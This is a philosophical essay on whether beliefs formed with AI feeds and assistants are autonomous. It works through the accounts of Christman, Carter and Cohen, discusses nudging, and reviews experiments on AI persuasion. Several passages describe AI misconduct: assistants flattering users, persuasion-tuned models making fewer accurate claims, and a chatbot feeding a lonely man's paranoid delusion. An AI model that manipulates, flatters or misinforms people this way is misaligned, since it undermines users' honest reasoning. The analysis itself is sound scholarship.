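Frankfurt was writing about free will, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* point out, but other philosophers adopted his account as a model of autonomy. Dworkin (1981) holds in *The Concept of Autonomy* that a person is autonomous only when she identifies with the influences that motivate her, through a process that meets certain constraints. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, describes Dworkin's two conditions as authenticity and procedural independence. Authenticity requires that a person identify with her beliefs, desires and values after critical reflection. Procedural independence requires that nothing has influenced that identification in a way that makes it alien to her. Dworkin later dropped the requirement that a person actually identify with her desires, and required only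 that she be able to ask whether she does.

Dworkin's first condition covers beliefs, but endorsing a belief is unlike endorsing a desire. A father may badly want to believe that his son is innocent, but that is no reason to think it true. To endorse a belief, a person has to judge on reflection that it is true, or at least that her evidence supports it. She will nearly always endorse what she already believes, because she is reconsidering the same question with the same information. Unlike unwilling addicts, unwilling believers are rare, though one example might be a passenger who knows the safety statistics and still can't shake the conviction that her plane will crash.

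The simple criterion is that a belief is autonomous if the person endorses it now, on reflection. She decides whether it passes, so nobody has to investigate her past. Her endorsement is also easy to record, which makes user ratings a tempting proxy for it. The criterion does exclude some beliefs, such as an impression that Dana got from a headline and would drop after a minute's thought, but it excludes very few settled ones.

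### Two women with the same mind

The main objection is that whatever produced the belief may have produced the endorsement too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that manipulation or oppression can taint a person's judgments about her own desires as badly as the desires themselves. If those judgments need a further endorsement, that endorsement needs another, which leads to an infinite regress. Cyr describes the usual kind of counterexample to Frankfurt, in which someone has recently been brainwashed into thinking that a heinous deed is the best course of action. Such a person could want to do the deed and also want that desire to move him.

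Requiring all of a person's attitudes to fit together doesn't help, because manipulation could produce a perfectly coherent set of desires, or even a coherent life, as John Christman points out in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). Less drastic influences can have a similar effect. Most participants in the research on slanted autocomplete noticed no change in their thinking, so they would presumably have endorsed their new opinions if asked.

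Carter adapts a case from Alfred Mele to show what is wrong with the simple criterion. Ann and Beth are psychological twins, meaning their minds are identical, but Ann got her belief about Cicero's scribe from a book, while scientists brainwashed Beth into the same belief. Presumably Beth seems to remember reading the book. If a friend asks each of them to think the belief over, they will go through the same thoughts and reach the same answer with the same confidence.

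If present endorsement were enough, Beth's belief would therefore be as autonomous as Ann's. Carter thinks it clearly isn't, and concludes that we should reject internalism about epistemic autonomy, the view that a belief's autonomy at a given time depends entirely on the believer's mental structure at that time.

Epistemologists often use psychological twins to support internalism about justification. If a demon deceives one of two people with identical minds, they still seem equally justified. Carter's conclusion is compatible with this. Beth may be just as justified as Ann, and her belief is just as true, so neither justification nor truth explains what is wrong with it. The remaining explanation is how she acquired the belief, which she can't discover by reflecting on what is already in her mind.

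### Christman's test

Christman's proposal is to tell her, at least in imagination. Carter restates it as a test for beliefs with three clauses:

1. The person is able to reflect adequately on the belief at the time in question.
2. Adequate reflection requires that she can represent an alternative to the belief, so that she can realistically imagine having that instead.
3. If she did reflect adequately on the belief, in light of a "minimally adequate account" of how it developed, she would not be alienated from it.

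The test depends on how the person would react if she reflected in this way, even if she never does and has no idea what her reaction would be. Beth would probably be appalled to learn about the scientists, while Ann would not mind learning about the book, so the test can distinguish them even though their minds are the same.

Christman illustrates the idea with a pianist. As an adult, a woman discovers that someone severely abused her in childhood, and that this person was also responsible for several of her skills and habits. As she comes to terms with the memories, she repudiates many of those skills and habits. She doesn't remember that her abuser also taught her the piano, which she plays well and loves. If somebody told her, she would feel alienated from her playing too. Christman concludes that she is not autonomous with respect to her playing, however much she enjoys it.

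Being alienated from a trait takes more than mild discomfort with it. Christman, quoted in *Autonomous by default* (Quante, 2012), explains that alienation involves feeling constrained by the trait and "wanting decidedly to repudiate it". He prefers non-alienation to identification as a condition because he finds identification ambiguous. If identification means merely acknowledging a trait, it is too weak, since an addict can acknowledge his addiction. If it means embracing the trait wholeheartedly, it is too strong, since most people have mixed feelings about parts of themselves. Quante objects that non-alienation has the same problem. If it rules out every degree of estrangement, it is about as demanding as wholehearted identification, but if it rules out only deep estrangement, it is too easy to satisfy.

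Quante's objection matters more for beliefs, because people hold them with different degrees of confidence. If Dana learned that her assistant had left out some unfavorable studies, she might go from 90% sure about grades to 65%. She would have neither repudiated her belief nor stood by it.

Christman did not design the test for beliefs like Dana's. His 1991 paper leaves open whether the model applies to belief formation, and his 2009 version is about "basic organizing values and commitments". Both versions also require that nothing inhibit or distort the person's reflection. He needs some requirement like this because, as he points out against a similar view by Robert Young, conditioning can be so strong that a person still identifies with a desire after she learns where it came from.

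### Carter's three counterexamples

Carter argues that reflective endorsement is neither necessary nor sufficient for a belief to be autonomously held. Two of his three examples are about Truetemp, a man with a thermometer secretly implanted in his head.

In the first, Truetemp believes that it was 84 degrees at noon yesterday. He got this belief by trusting an expert meteorologist, not from the implant. But a meteorologist treated him badly when he was a child, so he feels alienated from the belief when he discovers that it came from a meteorologist. He therefore fails the test, although he formed the belief in an ordinary way. If the belief is autonomous, passing the test can't be necessary for autonomy.

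The second example is mathematical knowledge. Carter argues that because mathematical truths could not have been otherwise, people can't realistically imagine an alternative to what they know, so they fail the second clause however they acquired the knowledge. He thinks the same is true of the belief that bachelors are unmarried. Like the first example, this is an argument that a belief need not pass the test to be autonomous.

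In the third example, Truetemp discovers that the implant gave him his belief that it is 104 degrees. He is a transhumanist, who welcomes the merging of people with machines, so he doesn't mind and passes the test. But Carter finds it implausible that the autonomy of this belief could depend on Truetemp's philosophy of technology. If the belief is not autonomous, passing the test isn't sufficient for autonomy.

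Carter presents the meteorologist as a problem for sufficiency and the transhumanist as a problem for necessity, but he seems to have them reversed. This doesn't affect his overall conclusion, since he needs one example of each kind and has both.

The mathematical example is the weakest of the three. The second clause requires an alternative to the attitude, and a person can often imagine having a different attitude toward something that could not have been false. Many people think at first that 91 is prime. Someone who has just learned that it is 7 times 13 can easily imagine still thinking it is prime, or being unsure. Carter's argument works better for "2 + 2 = 4", where it is hard to imagine sincerely believing anything else.

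### Counting only reasons that bear on truth

A defender of Christman could reply that feelings shouldn't count in a test for beliefs if they have nothing to do with whether the belief is true. On this version, a belief fails only if learning its history would lead the person to reject it for epistemic reasons, meaning reasons that bear on its truth. This handles the meteorologist case because Truetemp's childhood grievance is no evidence that yesterday's reading was wrong. The grievance therefore doesn't count, and his belief passes.

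The revision seems at first to deal with the transhumanist too. In *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, Killmister distinguishes between endorsing an attitude as reasonable and endorsing it as a reason for action. A woman may consider her fear of flying irrational but still see it as part of who she is, and so choose to drive. Truetemp might similarly welcome his implanted beliefs as an expression of his cyborg nature without judging them well supported, and the defender can insist that only endorsement based on that judgment counts.

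But Truetemp could easily supply it. An accurate account of where his belief came from would include the fact that the implant is an excellent thermometer, which is a very good reason to keep the belief. So he passes the revised test as well. However, he would get this reason only by learning the history. Afterward he could trust the implant as other people trust a kitchen thermometer, and his belief might then be his own. At present he has no idea why he believes that it is 104 degrees. His current belief passes the test only because he could come to hold a better-grounded one.

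The revised test also rejects some beliefs that it should accept. Dana's neighbor carefully worked out for himself from the district's records that a later start would cost nothing, unaware that a clerk had left out a bus route. If he learned how his belief arose, he would drop it for a good epistemic reason, even though he had reached it by his own thinking. A defender of the test would have to distinguish between learning that one was misinformed and learning that one's own thinking had played no part. That requires an account of when an influence replaces a person's thinking, which the criterion of acquisition is meant to provide. Endorsement can't provide it, because the neighbor and Beth might reject their beliefs with equal conviction.

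Limiting the test to epistemic reasons has another drawback. *Epistemic Autonomy and the Shaping of Our Epistemic Lives* (Kawall 2024) describes a First Nations student forced to attend a residential school, where teachers forbid her to use her own language. She may gain real knowledge there and still feel alienated from it, because it displaced her community's knowledge and ways of learning. Kawall concludes that the school has undermined her epistemic autonomy. Her beliefs about long division would still pass the revised test, since her grievance doesn't suggest that they are false. Both conclusions seem right, because she can hold those beliefs autonomously while having had far too little say in what she learned and how.

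Informed endorsement is therefore better used as evidence of autonomy than as its definition. If Dana would reject her belief on learning how she got it, that is a good reason to look more closely at what happened, but her willingness to keep it is much weaker evidence that she holds it autonomously.

### What Dana would have to know

The belief Dana holds in October is autonomous by the simple criterion. She has thought about the school day and written a letter about it, and she stands by both parts of her belief.

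Under the informed version, the result depends on what she learns. Someone could truthfully tell her that software chose her posts and an AI system answered her questions, but she already knew that, and it wouldn't trouble her. Someone could also truthfully tell her that the feed chose posts it predicted would hold her attention, that none came from families hurt by a later start, and that she never asked the assistant about such families. That might well disturb her. A "minimally adequate account" has to include whatever would matter to her, but no one can know what that is without knowing a good deal about her and the system.

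Dana may also react differently to the two parts of the belief. For the claim about sleep and grades, it makes sense to count only epistemic reasons. If the studies are sound, it doesn't matter much whether she likes the company that led her to them. It is less clear what would count as evidence for the judgment that these gains are worth the lost afternoons, and Christman's original question fits better there. If she learned that she had never considered the teenager with the supermarket shift, she might feel that she hadn't really made the judgment herself. Or she might consider him now and conclude that sleep still matters more, in which case she would hold the belief more firmly than before.

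Ordinary users are badly placed to get an accurate account of why they see what they see online. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who keeps seeing posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She infers that her own behavior must resemble theirs, and responds by limiting contact with her conservative relatives. But the system may be showing her these posts mainly because of the London neighborhood where she lives. Farah reflects on the origin of what she sees, as Christman's third clause describes, but she gets the origin wrong, so her reaction is little evidence of what she would endorse if she knew the truth. Brown argues that the explanation "users like you engaged with this" is no use to someone in Farah's position unless it specifies whether "like you" refers to behavior or location.

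### Endorsing the feed

Brown's main argument applies Frankfurt's distinction to what people watch. Recommender systems, the algorithms that choose and order posts, learn mostly from behavior. In one simplified scoring formula that Brown reproduces, a predicted comment counts three times as much as a predicted like, and a predicted share ten times as much, with deductions for probable clickbait and low-quality news. But behavior is a poor guide to second-order desires. If a user pauses on a video for twelve seconds, the system records the same pause whether he enjoyed the video, found it eye-catching but a waste of time, hated it, or looked away because his wife was talking to him.

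People seem to want to use their phones differently from how they use them. Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which 78% of participants set binding limits on their own screen time and kept using them into the final weeks, without being paid to. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%.

These second-order desires are about what to watch, not what to believe, so Brown's argument doesn't directly show that the resulting beliefs are inauthentic. Dana could endorse her belief about the school day and regret the hours of scrolling that led to it. But the argument does suggest a better time to ask for her endorsement. In early September, before she had any view about start times, Dana could have said what she wanted from her feed on local questions, perhaps posts from families on both sides. The feed could not yet have shaped that answer by persuading her about school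 hours. Agreeing to a source in advance isn't enough for autonomy, as Truetemp's case would show if he had paid for his own surgery. But Dana's September answer would at least provide a standard for judging what she saw that her later opinion hadn't influenced.

Brown's own proposals include surveying users about their preferences and letting them tell a conversational recommender what they want. But many users ignore the controls they already have, and a feed that shows only what a person asks for may never surprise her into noticing something about herself. The journalist Ellie House, for example, realized she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending bisexual-themed stories and playlists, which she probably would not have requested.

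### Accepting someone else's words

A chatbot raises a further problem because it can supply the words in which a person reflects. *Epistemic Autonomy & LLM-Enhanced Deliberation* (2026), a conference paper, describes the risk that someone too quickly accepts a conversation partner's formulation as what she "really wants to say". It also suggests that talking with an AI system might instead help people consider reasons more fully and reflect on their aims. It proposes that the outcome depends partly on the user's conceptual abilities, such as noticing an ambiguity or telling two similar thoughts apart.

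Dana's letter to the school board could easily have gone wrong in this way. She had a vague sense that the early start was bad for teenagers. The assistant's draft called the schedule "a public health problem", and she thought, yes, that's exactly what I mean. But she may not have meant anything so definite. She might have been thinking mostly about grades, or about how miserable her nephew is in the mornings. Once she accepts the phrase, she will use it when she asks herself what she thinks, and it will seem to express a view she had all along.

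A thought can be Dana's own even if it took shape in conversation. In Brown's example, an unhappy lawyer realizes that she wants to be a painter only after a colleague asks whether she had always seen herself working as a lawyer. Her desire takes shape in response to his question, but she still has to find the answer. The assistant, by contrast, gave Dana a finished sentence that she only had to agree with. She could find out how much of it was hers by closing the draft and writing down, in her own words, why she wants the change. If she writes about her nephew and never mentions public health, she agreed to the sentence too soon.

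## How the belief was acquired: persuasion, bypassing and the power to give a belief up

Dana's neighbor and Beth might both give up their beliefs if they learned where those beliefs came from, but only the neighbor reached his by his own thinking. The criterion of acquisition is meant to distinguish such cases by how each person came to hold the belief.

### Why Carter adds a condition to knowledge

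Carter bases his version of the criterion on Truetemp, the man with the implanted thermometer. He argues that upgrading the device doesn't give Truetemp knowledge, because Truetemp acquires each added belief in the same way as the original. If he doesn't know the temperature when the device compels him to believe it, he still doesn't know it when the device also compels him to believe a good reason for it.

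Carter's most advanced device is a response to John Greco's suggestion that a real cognitive ability is sensitive to a person's other ways of forming beliefs. For example, a driver who seems to see water on a hot road may remember that heat causes mirages and discount what she sees. The device gives Truetemp this sensitivity too, but only by taking control of his other ways of forming beliefs.

Carter infers from a few cases that knowledge requires autonomy in addition to every truth-related condition. His argument would fail if someone found a truth-related condition that no device could satisfy.

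### From Mele's account to Carter's definition

Carter starts from Alfred Mele's work on moral responsibility. In Mele's account, an attitude isn't autonomous if the person acquired it by compulsion, meaning that it bypassed her mental faculties and she can't give it up or even weaken it. Carter's first version applies this to beliefs, so that a belief isn't autonomous if its acquisition bypassed the person's faculties and, as a result, she can't give it up.

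Carter keeps the requirement about shedding, rather than relying on bypassing alone, because of another version of the story in which Truetemp can easily drop his belief about the temperature. He examines the belief freely, finds that the mechanism behind it is reliable, and keeps it. Carter thinks this Truetemp may well know the temperature, even though his belief came from the implant.

Carter then makes three changes. The first is to count processes that preempt a person's faculties, by acting before she has any, along with those that bypass them. If surgeons installed the device in a newborn, who has no developed faculties to bypass, the resulting beliefs would still not be autonomous.

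Second, a person can use her faculties without this making any real difference. In *Partially Autonomous Belief*, Schwengerer recounts an example from Carter's later book. A team wants to implant facts about aeronautics in a lazy man named Julian, and lets him veto any of them. In one version he is very drunk and approves everything. In another he is sober, but the team is in a hurry and won't let him consult books or a computer, so he approves whatever sounds plausible given the little he knows. Julian uses his faculties both times, but Carter denies that this makes the beliefs autonomous. He therefore replaces "faculties" with "competences", a term from Ernest Sosa. A cognitive competence is a disposition to reach the truth reliably when one is in good shape and the situation is suitable, just as a competent driver stays on the road when she is sober and the road isn't icy.

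Third, almost any belief could disappear somehow. Lightning might rearrange Truetemp's brain, for example. Carter therefore asks whether the person could shed the belief "easily enough", which he explains in terms of situations close to her actual one.

In the final version, a person's belief is epistemically autonomous at a given time if and only if it has a compulsion-free history at that time. It has such a history if and only if the following are not both true:

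1. She came to acquire the belief in a way that bypasses or preempts her cognitive competences.
2. The bypassing or preemption of those competences results in her being unable to easily enough shed the belief.

A belief can therefore meet Carter's definition of autonomy in three ways. The person's competences may have produced it, she may be able to give it up easily enough, or she may be unable to give it up for a reason unrelated to how she acquired it. Suppose a stage hypnotist convinces a man that his village once had a castle. The hypnosis soon wears off, but by then his friends all believe it too, and he can't bear to disagree with them. Carter's definition arguably counts his belief as autonomous, because his friends, not the hypnosis, now keep him from giving it up.

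### Two objections to the definition

Chris Tweedt, reviewing Carter's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects that the second clause allows implanted beliefs to count as autonomous. A device could rewire Truetemp's whole mind without his permission and also make him drop any belief once he met enough evidence against it. He could then easily give up his temperature beliefs, so they would pass Carter's test, although Carter denies that they are autonomous in such a case. Tweedt recommends removing the second clause and judging beliefs by their history alone.

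That would be too strict. A woman might believe that a brand of car is safe because she heard a jingle as a child, then read the crash tests as an adult and find that it is. Her belief is now her own, even though she acquired it badly. Sylvan suggests a better repair, on which such a belief becomes autonomous if the person competently keeps it after critical scrutiny. This also explains why Carter's example of Truetemp, who examines his implanted belief, is persuasive. The definition requires only that Truetemp be able to revise the belief, but in the example he has investigated it.

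Sylvan also doubts that autonomy is a separate condition on knowledge. In Sosa's theory, a person knows something when her belief is accurate and its accuracy manifests her competence. If a process bypassed her competences and she has never used them on the belief since, the belief's accuracy can't manifest them, so Sosa can already explain why Truetemp doesn't know. Carter might reply by imagining a device that compels a belief and still satisfies Sosa's condition. Sylvan answers that a compelled belief can't manifest the believer's own sensitivity to reasons, just as no device could satisfy Carter's own autonomy condition by compulsion. This seems right, and if it is, Carter hasn't shown that knowledge requires autonomy as a separate condition.

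Whether Dana's belief is her own doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved. But Sylvan's requirement that a person's competence formed or sustained the belief is more useful than requiring only the absence of compulsion, because it makes us consider what Dana's thinking contributed. It also allows for some bad influences on her. Sylvan's example is a North Korean who trusts state television out of patriotism and can still learn about the local weather from it.

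### Beliefs that are partly one's own

A process can also partly bypass someone's competences. Schwengerer's main evidence is research on processing fluency, the ease with which people take in information. In one experiment, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Lima is in Peru" in colors that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People more often judged the easily readable statements to be true. Other researchers found that people thought unfamiliar sayings were more accurate when they rhymed, at least if nobody had warned them about the effect. Repetition also makes claims seem truer. A statement's color or rhyme has nothing to do with whether it is true, so responding to it can't be part of a competence. But people usually think about a statement too, so their belief depends on both their thinking and how easily they took the statement in.

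Schwengerer illustrates this with Tom and Ella, who are looking for work and wonder why jobs are scarce. Some politicians blame an intricate conspiracy, while others blame a recession and repeat the slogan "Recession in session" all over the country. Tom and Ella both weigh the arguments and become so sure about the recession that they would struggle to change their minds. The arguments alone would have convinced Ella, who is an economist, but they wouldn't have convinced Tom if the explanation hadn't been simple and catchy. Schwengerer thinks Ella knows that the recession is responsible but Tom doesn't, even if Tom is right and has good reasons. Schwengerer calls Tom's competences "doxastically inert" because they don't determine by themselves whether he believes it, and proposes adding inertness to bypassing and preemption in Carter's definition.

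This amendment is more relevant to Dana than brainwashing is, because assistants write very readable prose. Suppose she would have remained undecided if she had read the same findings about sleep in a dense table. Her competences may then have been inert, even though she followed every sentence of the assistant's answer. But if the table would have left her undecided only because she couldn't tell which column was which, the assistant's clarity helped her use her competences. To apply Schwengerer's test, we would have to know whether she was responding to the evidence the prose made clear or to how easy it was to read.

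The amendment also treats belief as all or nothing. The evidence might make Dana 60% confident, and the fluent prose might raise this to 90%. She would lean the same way without the prose, so her competences could count as decisive, but a third of her confidence would come from the prose.

### Do rankings, frames and compliments bypass reasoning?

Philosophers have debated similar influences under the name of nudging, which means steering people by arranging how options appear, without removing any. Many critics say that nudges bypass reasoning and so threaten autonomy. In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019), Levy argues that well-designed nudges give people reasons. If an employer makes a pension plan the default, employees may take this as an implicit recommendation, which can be sensible to follow. Levy discusses an experiment in which 54% of lung specialists ordered a CT scan for a patient,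 but only 29% of those who learned that somebody had already ordered one cancelled it. The experimenters saw this as a bias because they thought only clinical information should matter. Levy replies that another qualified person's decision is evidence about what the patient needs.

Grundmann (2021), in *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*, objects that Levy has to show that his rational explanation is what actually moves people, not just that it is possible. One test is to remove the supposed reason and see whether the influence remains. If shoppers learn that a supermarket arranged its products at random, they no longer have any reason to treat the ones at eye level as recommended. Grundmann expects that they would still slightly favor those products because they are easier to reach. He also cites Solomon Asch's experiment, in which people agreed with a group's obviously wrong judgment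 about the length of a line 37% of the time. Grundmann admits that his conclusion is tentative and that settling the matter would take much more research.

His test applies to ranking. Dana may take the first post in her feed to be the most important, as she might with a librarian's reading list. But the feed orders posts mostly by how well they are predicted to hold her attention, so a post's position is little evidence about school hours. If she learns this and stops giving the top posts extra weight, she was responding to a reason, though a bad one. If she keeps giving them extra weight, the ranking is influencing her in a way that bypasses her reasoning. The research on slanted autocomplete suggests that some AI influence also bypasses reasoning, since warning people about the AI did not protect them.

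Framing is similar. An assistant could truthfully tell Dana either that six in ten districts improved their grades or that four in ten did not. She might hear the positive version as a recommendation, which would fit Levy's account. But Grundmann points out that frames also affect people when they consider hypothetical cases in which nobody is recommending anything.

Grundmann thinks feelings are the hardest case for Levy. He imagines party members who refuse to accept that their charismatic leader is guilty of murder, despite the evidence, until a public relations manager makes the leader look unsympathetic and suspicious. Their new dislike is not a reason to think him guilty. Flattery may work partly this way. If the assistant calls Dana's argument perceptive, she may take that as an informed assessment. That would be a reason for more confidence if the assistant didn't praise nearly everyone's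 arguments. But she may also become more confident just because the compliment feels good, and that part of the effect bypasses her reasoning.

For such cases, Levy suggests in an earlier paper, *Nudges in a post-truth world*, that a process is part of reasoning when it regularly and reliably supports better deliberation. Trusting the top of a list might meet this standard in libraries but not in feeds. He also compares harmful nudges to lies, which damage autonomy by supplying bad reasons rather than by bypassing reasoning. If that comparison holds, Dana's autonomy could suffer even though the first clause of Carter's definition doesn't apply to her. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, worries that even when someone reasons well in response to a nudge, the designer may be relying on her to reason her way to the designer's own goal.

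In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, Enoch (2023) explains the problem without relying on bypassing. He imagines that he keeps kosher but has a weakness for bacon, so a cafeteria owner places the bacon away from eye level. He can still take it, so he keeps control over the choice, which he calls sovereignty. He also acts in line with his deep commitments, which he calls non-alienation. But his control is no longer the reason his action matches his commitments. A good explanation of why he didn't take the bacon would have to mention the owner.

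Enoch's paper is about choices, but the idea carries over to Dana's judgment that sleep matters more than free afternoons. She is free to change her mind, and the judgment fits her values. Yet if a good explanation of why she made it has to mention that the assistant put sleep at the top of its answer, then her own weighing of the two played a smaller part in it than it should have. But Enoch doesn't want every outside cause to count against autonomy. He treats as harmless, for example, a cafeteria owner's placement of dishes with no intention of nudging anyone, perhaps just to maximize profits. A feed that orders posts to hold people's attention looks much like that cafeteria, so on Enoch's account it may not count against autonomy either, even if it affects Dana's belief as much as deliberate steering would.

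### What makes AI persuasive

Experiments on persuasion can show how much of an AI system's influence depends on the reasons it gives. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked more than two thousand Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Participants then exchanged three rounds of messages with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against the theory with some of them and discussed an unrelated topic with the others. The arguments reduced belief in the theory by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. In a follow-up that varied the model's instructions, most of the changes made little difference, but the effect largely disappeared when the model had to argue without facts or evidence.

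Those participants moved away from claims that were mostly false. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied ordinary political opinions in three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation, averaging nine minutes, in which a model tried to persuade them of a set position on one of 707 issues. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in average agreement between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

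Conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word written message, by 41% for one model and 52% for another. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained. Adapting the arguments to information the model had about the person added less than half a point on average.

Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the models different persuasion strategies. Concentrating on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values was less effective than supplying information. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. The researchers didn't vary the number of claims separately, so some other feature of these replies may have contributed, but the conspiracy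 follow-up also suggests that the apparent evidence matters.

More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. An automated check rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but for GPT-4o's March 2025 version, the share fell from 78% under other strategies to 62% when it was told to use information. The researchers also trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion, and had assistants send the highest-scoring of at least a dozen candidate replies. For the open-source models, this added 2.3 points of persuasion and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The false claims don't seem to have increased persuasion, since one model became less accurate but no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make up information. Accuracy may fall because a model trying to produce many claims runs out of true ones that help its case.

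These findings are evidence against the idea that AI persuasion mostly works by tricks that avoid people's reasoning. Participants read apparent evidence and changed their opinions in its direction, as reasonable people do. They seem to have used their competences in doing so, which means that the persuasion did not bypass those competences on the most natural reading of Carter's first clause.

However, Carter requires a suitable situation as well as a working mind. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods they studied would produce about 22 checkable claims per conversation, nearly 30% of them inaccurate. In a conversation of average length, that would be one claim every 25 seconds. A participant could hardly check them all, so she would have to go by what sounded plausible, much as Julian did when the team wouldn't let him consult a book. If Julian's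 situation bypassed his competences, her situation may have bypassed hers too. But this reading may be too broad, because a student in a fast-paced lecture can't check much either, and she can still learn from it.

### Almost everything passes

Even if we accept the strict reading of the first clause, most AI-mediated beliefs still count as autonomous because of the second. Nothing in these experiments suggests that participants were unable to give up their new opinions. Much of the effect faded within a month, although fading isn't the same as revising an opinion in response to reasons. People who used slanted autocomplete could presumably also have changed their minds if shown good arguments for the other side. Dana would probably be less confident about grades if she read a large, careful study that found no improvement.

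Nudged beliefs are almost guaranteed to count as autonomous on Carter's definition. Grundmann defines doxastic nudging, the nudging of beliefs, as an influence that leaves the person able to revise the belief in light of further evidence, which is how he distinguishes it from brainwashing. If the person can revise the belief easily enough, it meets Carter's definition even if the nudge bypassed their reasoning altogether.

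Carter was looking for a minimum condition on knowledge, and it would be odd if every badly chosen default or flattering remark prevented people from knowing things. His definition can still identify extreme cases. A lonely man might talk to a chatbot every night for months, sleeping very little, until he is certain that his neighbors are spying on him and treats all contrary evidence as part of the plot. That belief could fail both clauses. But a definition that identifies only such cases is little help in assessing the beliefs that most people form with AI.

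Measuring sheddability by degrees would make the criterion more discriminating. A well-supported belief should be hard to give up, so the test should be whether the person's confidence changes as much as the new evidence warrants. Suppose Dana is 90% confident that grades would rise (odds of 9 to 1) and reads a study whose result would be four times as likely if they wouldn't. Her odds should fall to 9 to 4, or about 69%. Someone who started at 99% should still be about 96% confident after reading the same study. If Dana stays at 90%, her belief is less sheddable than it should be, though still far more sheddable than Truetemp's.

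This measure still assumes that she encounters the evidence. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, considers how AI could make a belief harder to revise even when someone remains free to revise it. In the paper's example, Claire grew up in a racist environment and came to believe that white people are superior. She later learns that science doesn't support this and wants to stop believing it. Coeckelbergh describes three obstacles. Propagandists may use AI to target her with racist messages. Her social media may leave out people who disagree, or lead her to distrust them. And AI may keep showing her correlations, such as one between skin color and success in her society, without explaining their causes. She could still do her own research and change her mind, but keeping the belief takes less effort.

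Coeckelbergh's argument is about possible effects and doesn't measure how much harder AI makes it for people like Claire to give up a belief. But it identifies something that Carter's definition misses. The definition's second clause counts only difficulties that result from how a person acquired her belief, and Claire acquired hers before AI was involved. A feed can also keep evidence from her without impairing her ability to respond to it, so her belief might be easy to give up in principle and still last for years.

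Dana's situation is a milder version of this. One good study could make her less sure about grades, but her feed has never shown her a study that found no improvement, and she has never asked her assistant to look for one.

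## Counterfactual robustness: would the belief survive a different AI?

A different assistant might have told Dana about such a study unprompted. Suppose her cousin Ruth lives in a similar town, asks another company's assistant the same questions, and ends up firmly in favor of the 7:30 start. Ruth's assistant was as well informed as Dana's and gave as many reasons. When the cousins discuss their views, Ruth's husband tells them both, "You only believe that because of the app you use." His objection motivates the criterion of counterfactual robustness, which requires that a person would have reached the same belief if features of the AI that are irrelevant to the truth, such as its slant or wording, had been different.

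### Twins, graduate schools and assistants

Philosophers discussed remarks like this long before chatbots existed, under the name "irrelevant influences". In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, G. A. Cohen (2000) imagines identical twins who are raised apart, one as a devout Presbyterian and the other as a devout Roman Catholic. When they meet at twenty, each already knows how to answer the other's arguments. But each realizes that she would almost certainly have her sister's religion if they had swapped homes, and Cohen thinks this should make it harder for both to keep their beliefs. He felt the same unease about his own egalitarian politics, which he learned in a communist home in Montreal.

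His other example is philosophical rather than religious or political. In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study, mainly because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. At Oxford he learned to distinguish analytic statements, which are true because of their words' meaning alone ("all bachelors are unmarried"), from synthetic ones, whose truth also depends on something else. Harvard's leading philosopher, W. V. Quine, rejected this distinction, and so did most people who studied there. Cohen studied Quine's arguments hard and decided they were bad. Still, he couldn't believe that the students at each school had just happened to agree with their teachers. He concluded that in some sense he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, which is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

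Cohen doesn't mean that such beliefs have no grounds, or that people hold them without thinking. His point is that upbringing or schooling explains why someone believes one thing and not its rival. So Dana can't answer Ruth's husband by listing her reasons, since Ruth has a list too. Adapted to her case, Cohen's argument goes like this:

1. If Dana had asked Ruth's assistant, she would now believe that the school should keep its hours.
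2. Which assistant she asked has no bearing on when the school should start.
3. Dana can't justifiably believe that her grounds are better than the ones Ruth's assistant would have given her for the opposite view.
4. A person lacks good reason to believe something over its rival if she can't justifiably believe that her grounds for it are better than the grounds for the rival.
5. So Dana lacks good reason for her belief, and it is irrational for her to keep it once she realizes this.

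Cohen was not sure his argument was sound, but he found it hard to say where it went wrong. He did think some beliefs escape it. A man who knows the earth is round would have thought it flat if his parents had taught him so, but this needn't trouble him because his grounds are overwhelming, so the third premise is false in his case. Knowing a deeper case for one's own view is not enough to escape the argument. Dana may well know a richer case for a later start than against it, but she has no reason to think Ruth's case for the present hours is any less rich.

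### When a contingent origin is a reason for doubt

Saying that someone holds a belief "because" of something doesn't always discredit the belief. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) believes that his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. His memory is both part of the cause of his belief and his ground for it. Similarly, "Dana believes it because she asked an assistant" might only mean that the assistant told her about some good studies.

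In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) argues that learning of an irrelevant influence matters when it gives a person reason to think she has made a mistake. She imagines an experiment in which you watch a short video, read some data on pet therapy, and conclude that it helps elderly patients. An email then tells you that half the videos contained subliminal cues that made viewers read the data that way, and that the experimenters won't disclose which kind you saw. You now have about a 50% chance of having misread the data. You can't reassure yourself by thinking, "But pet therapy does work, so I must have seen the other video," because that relies on the very judgment in doubt. The experimenter could have been primed too, but she has no evidence that she was, so she needn't worry.

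Vavova's principle is that you must revise your confidence in a belief, as far as you can, to the extent that you have good independent reason to think it is mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rest on the belief in question or on the arguments for it. She rejects the stronger principle that you must revise whenever you lack independent reason to think you are right. Nobody has independent grounds for trusting all her beliefs at once, so that principle would lead to a very general skepticism.

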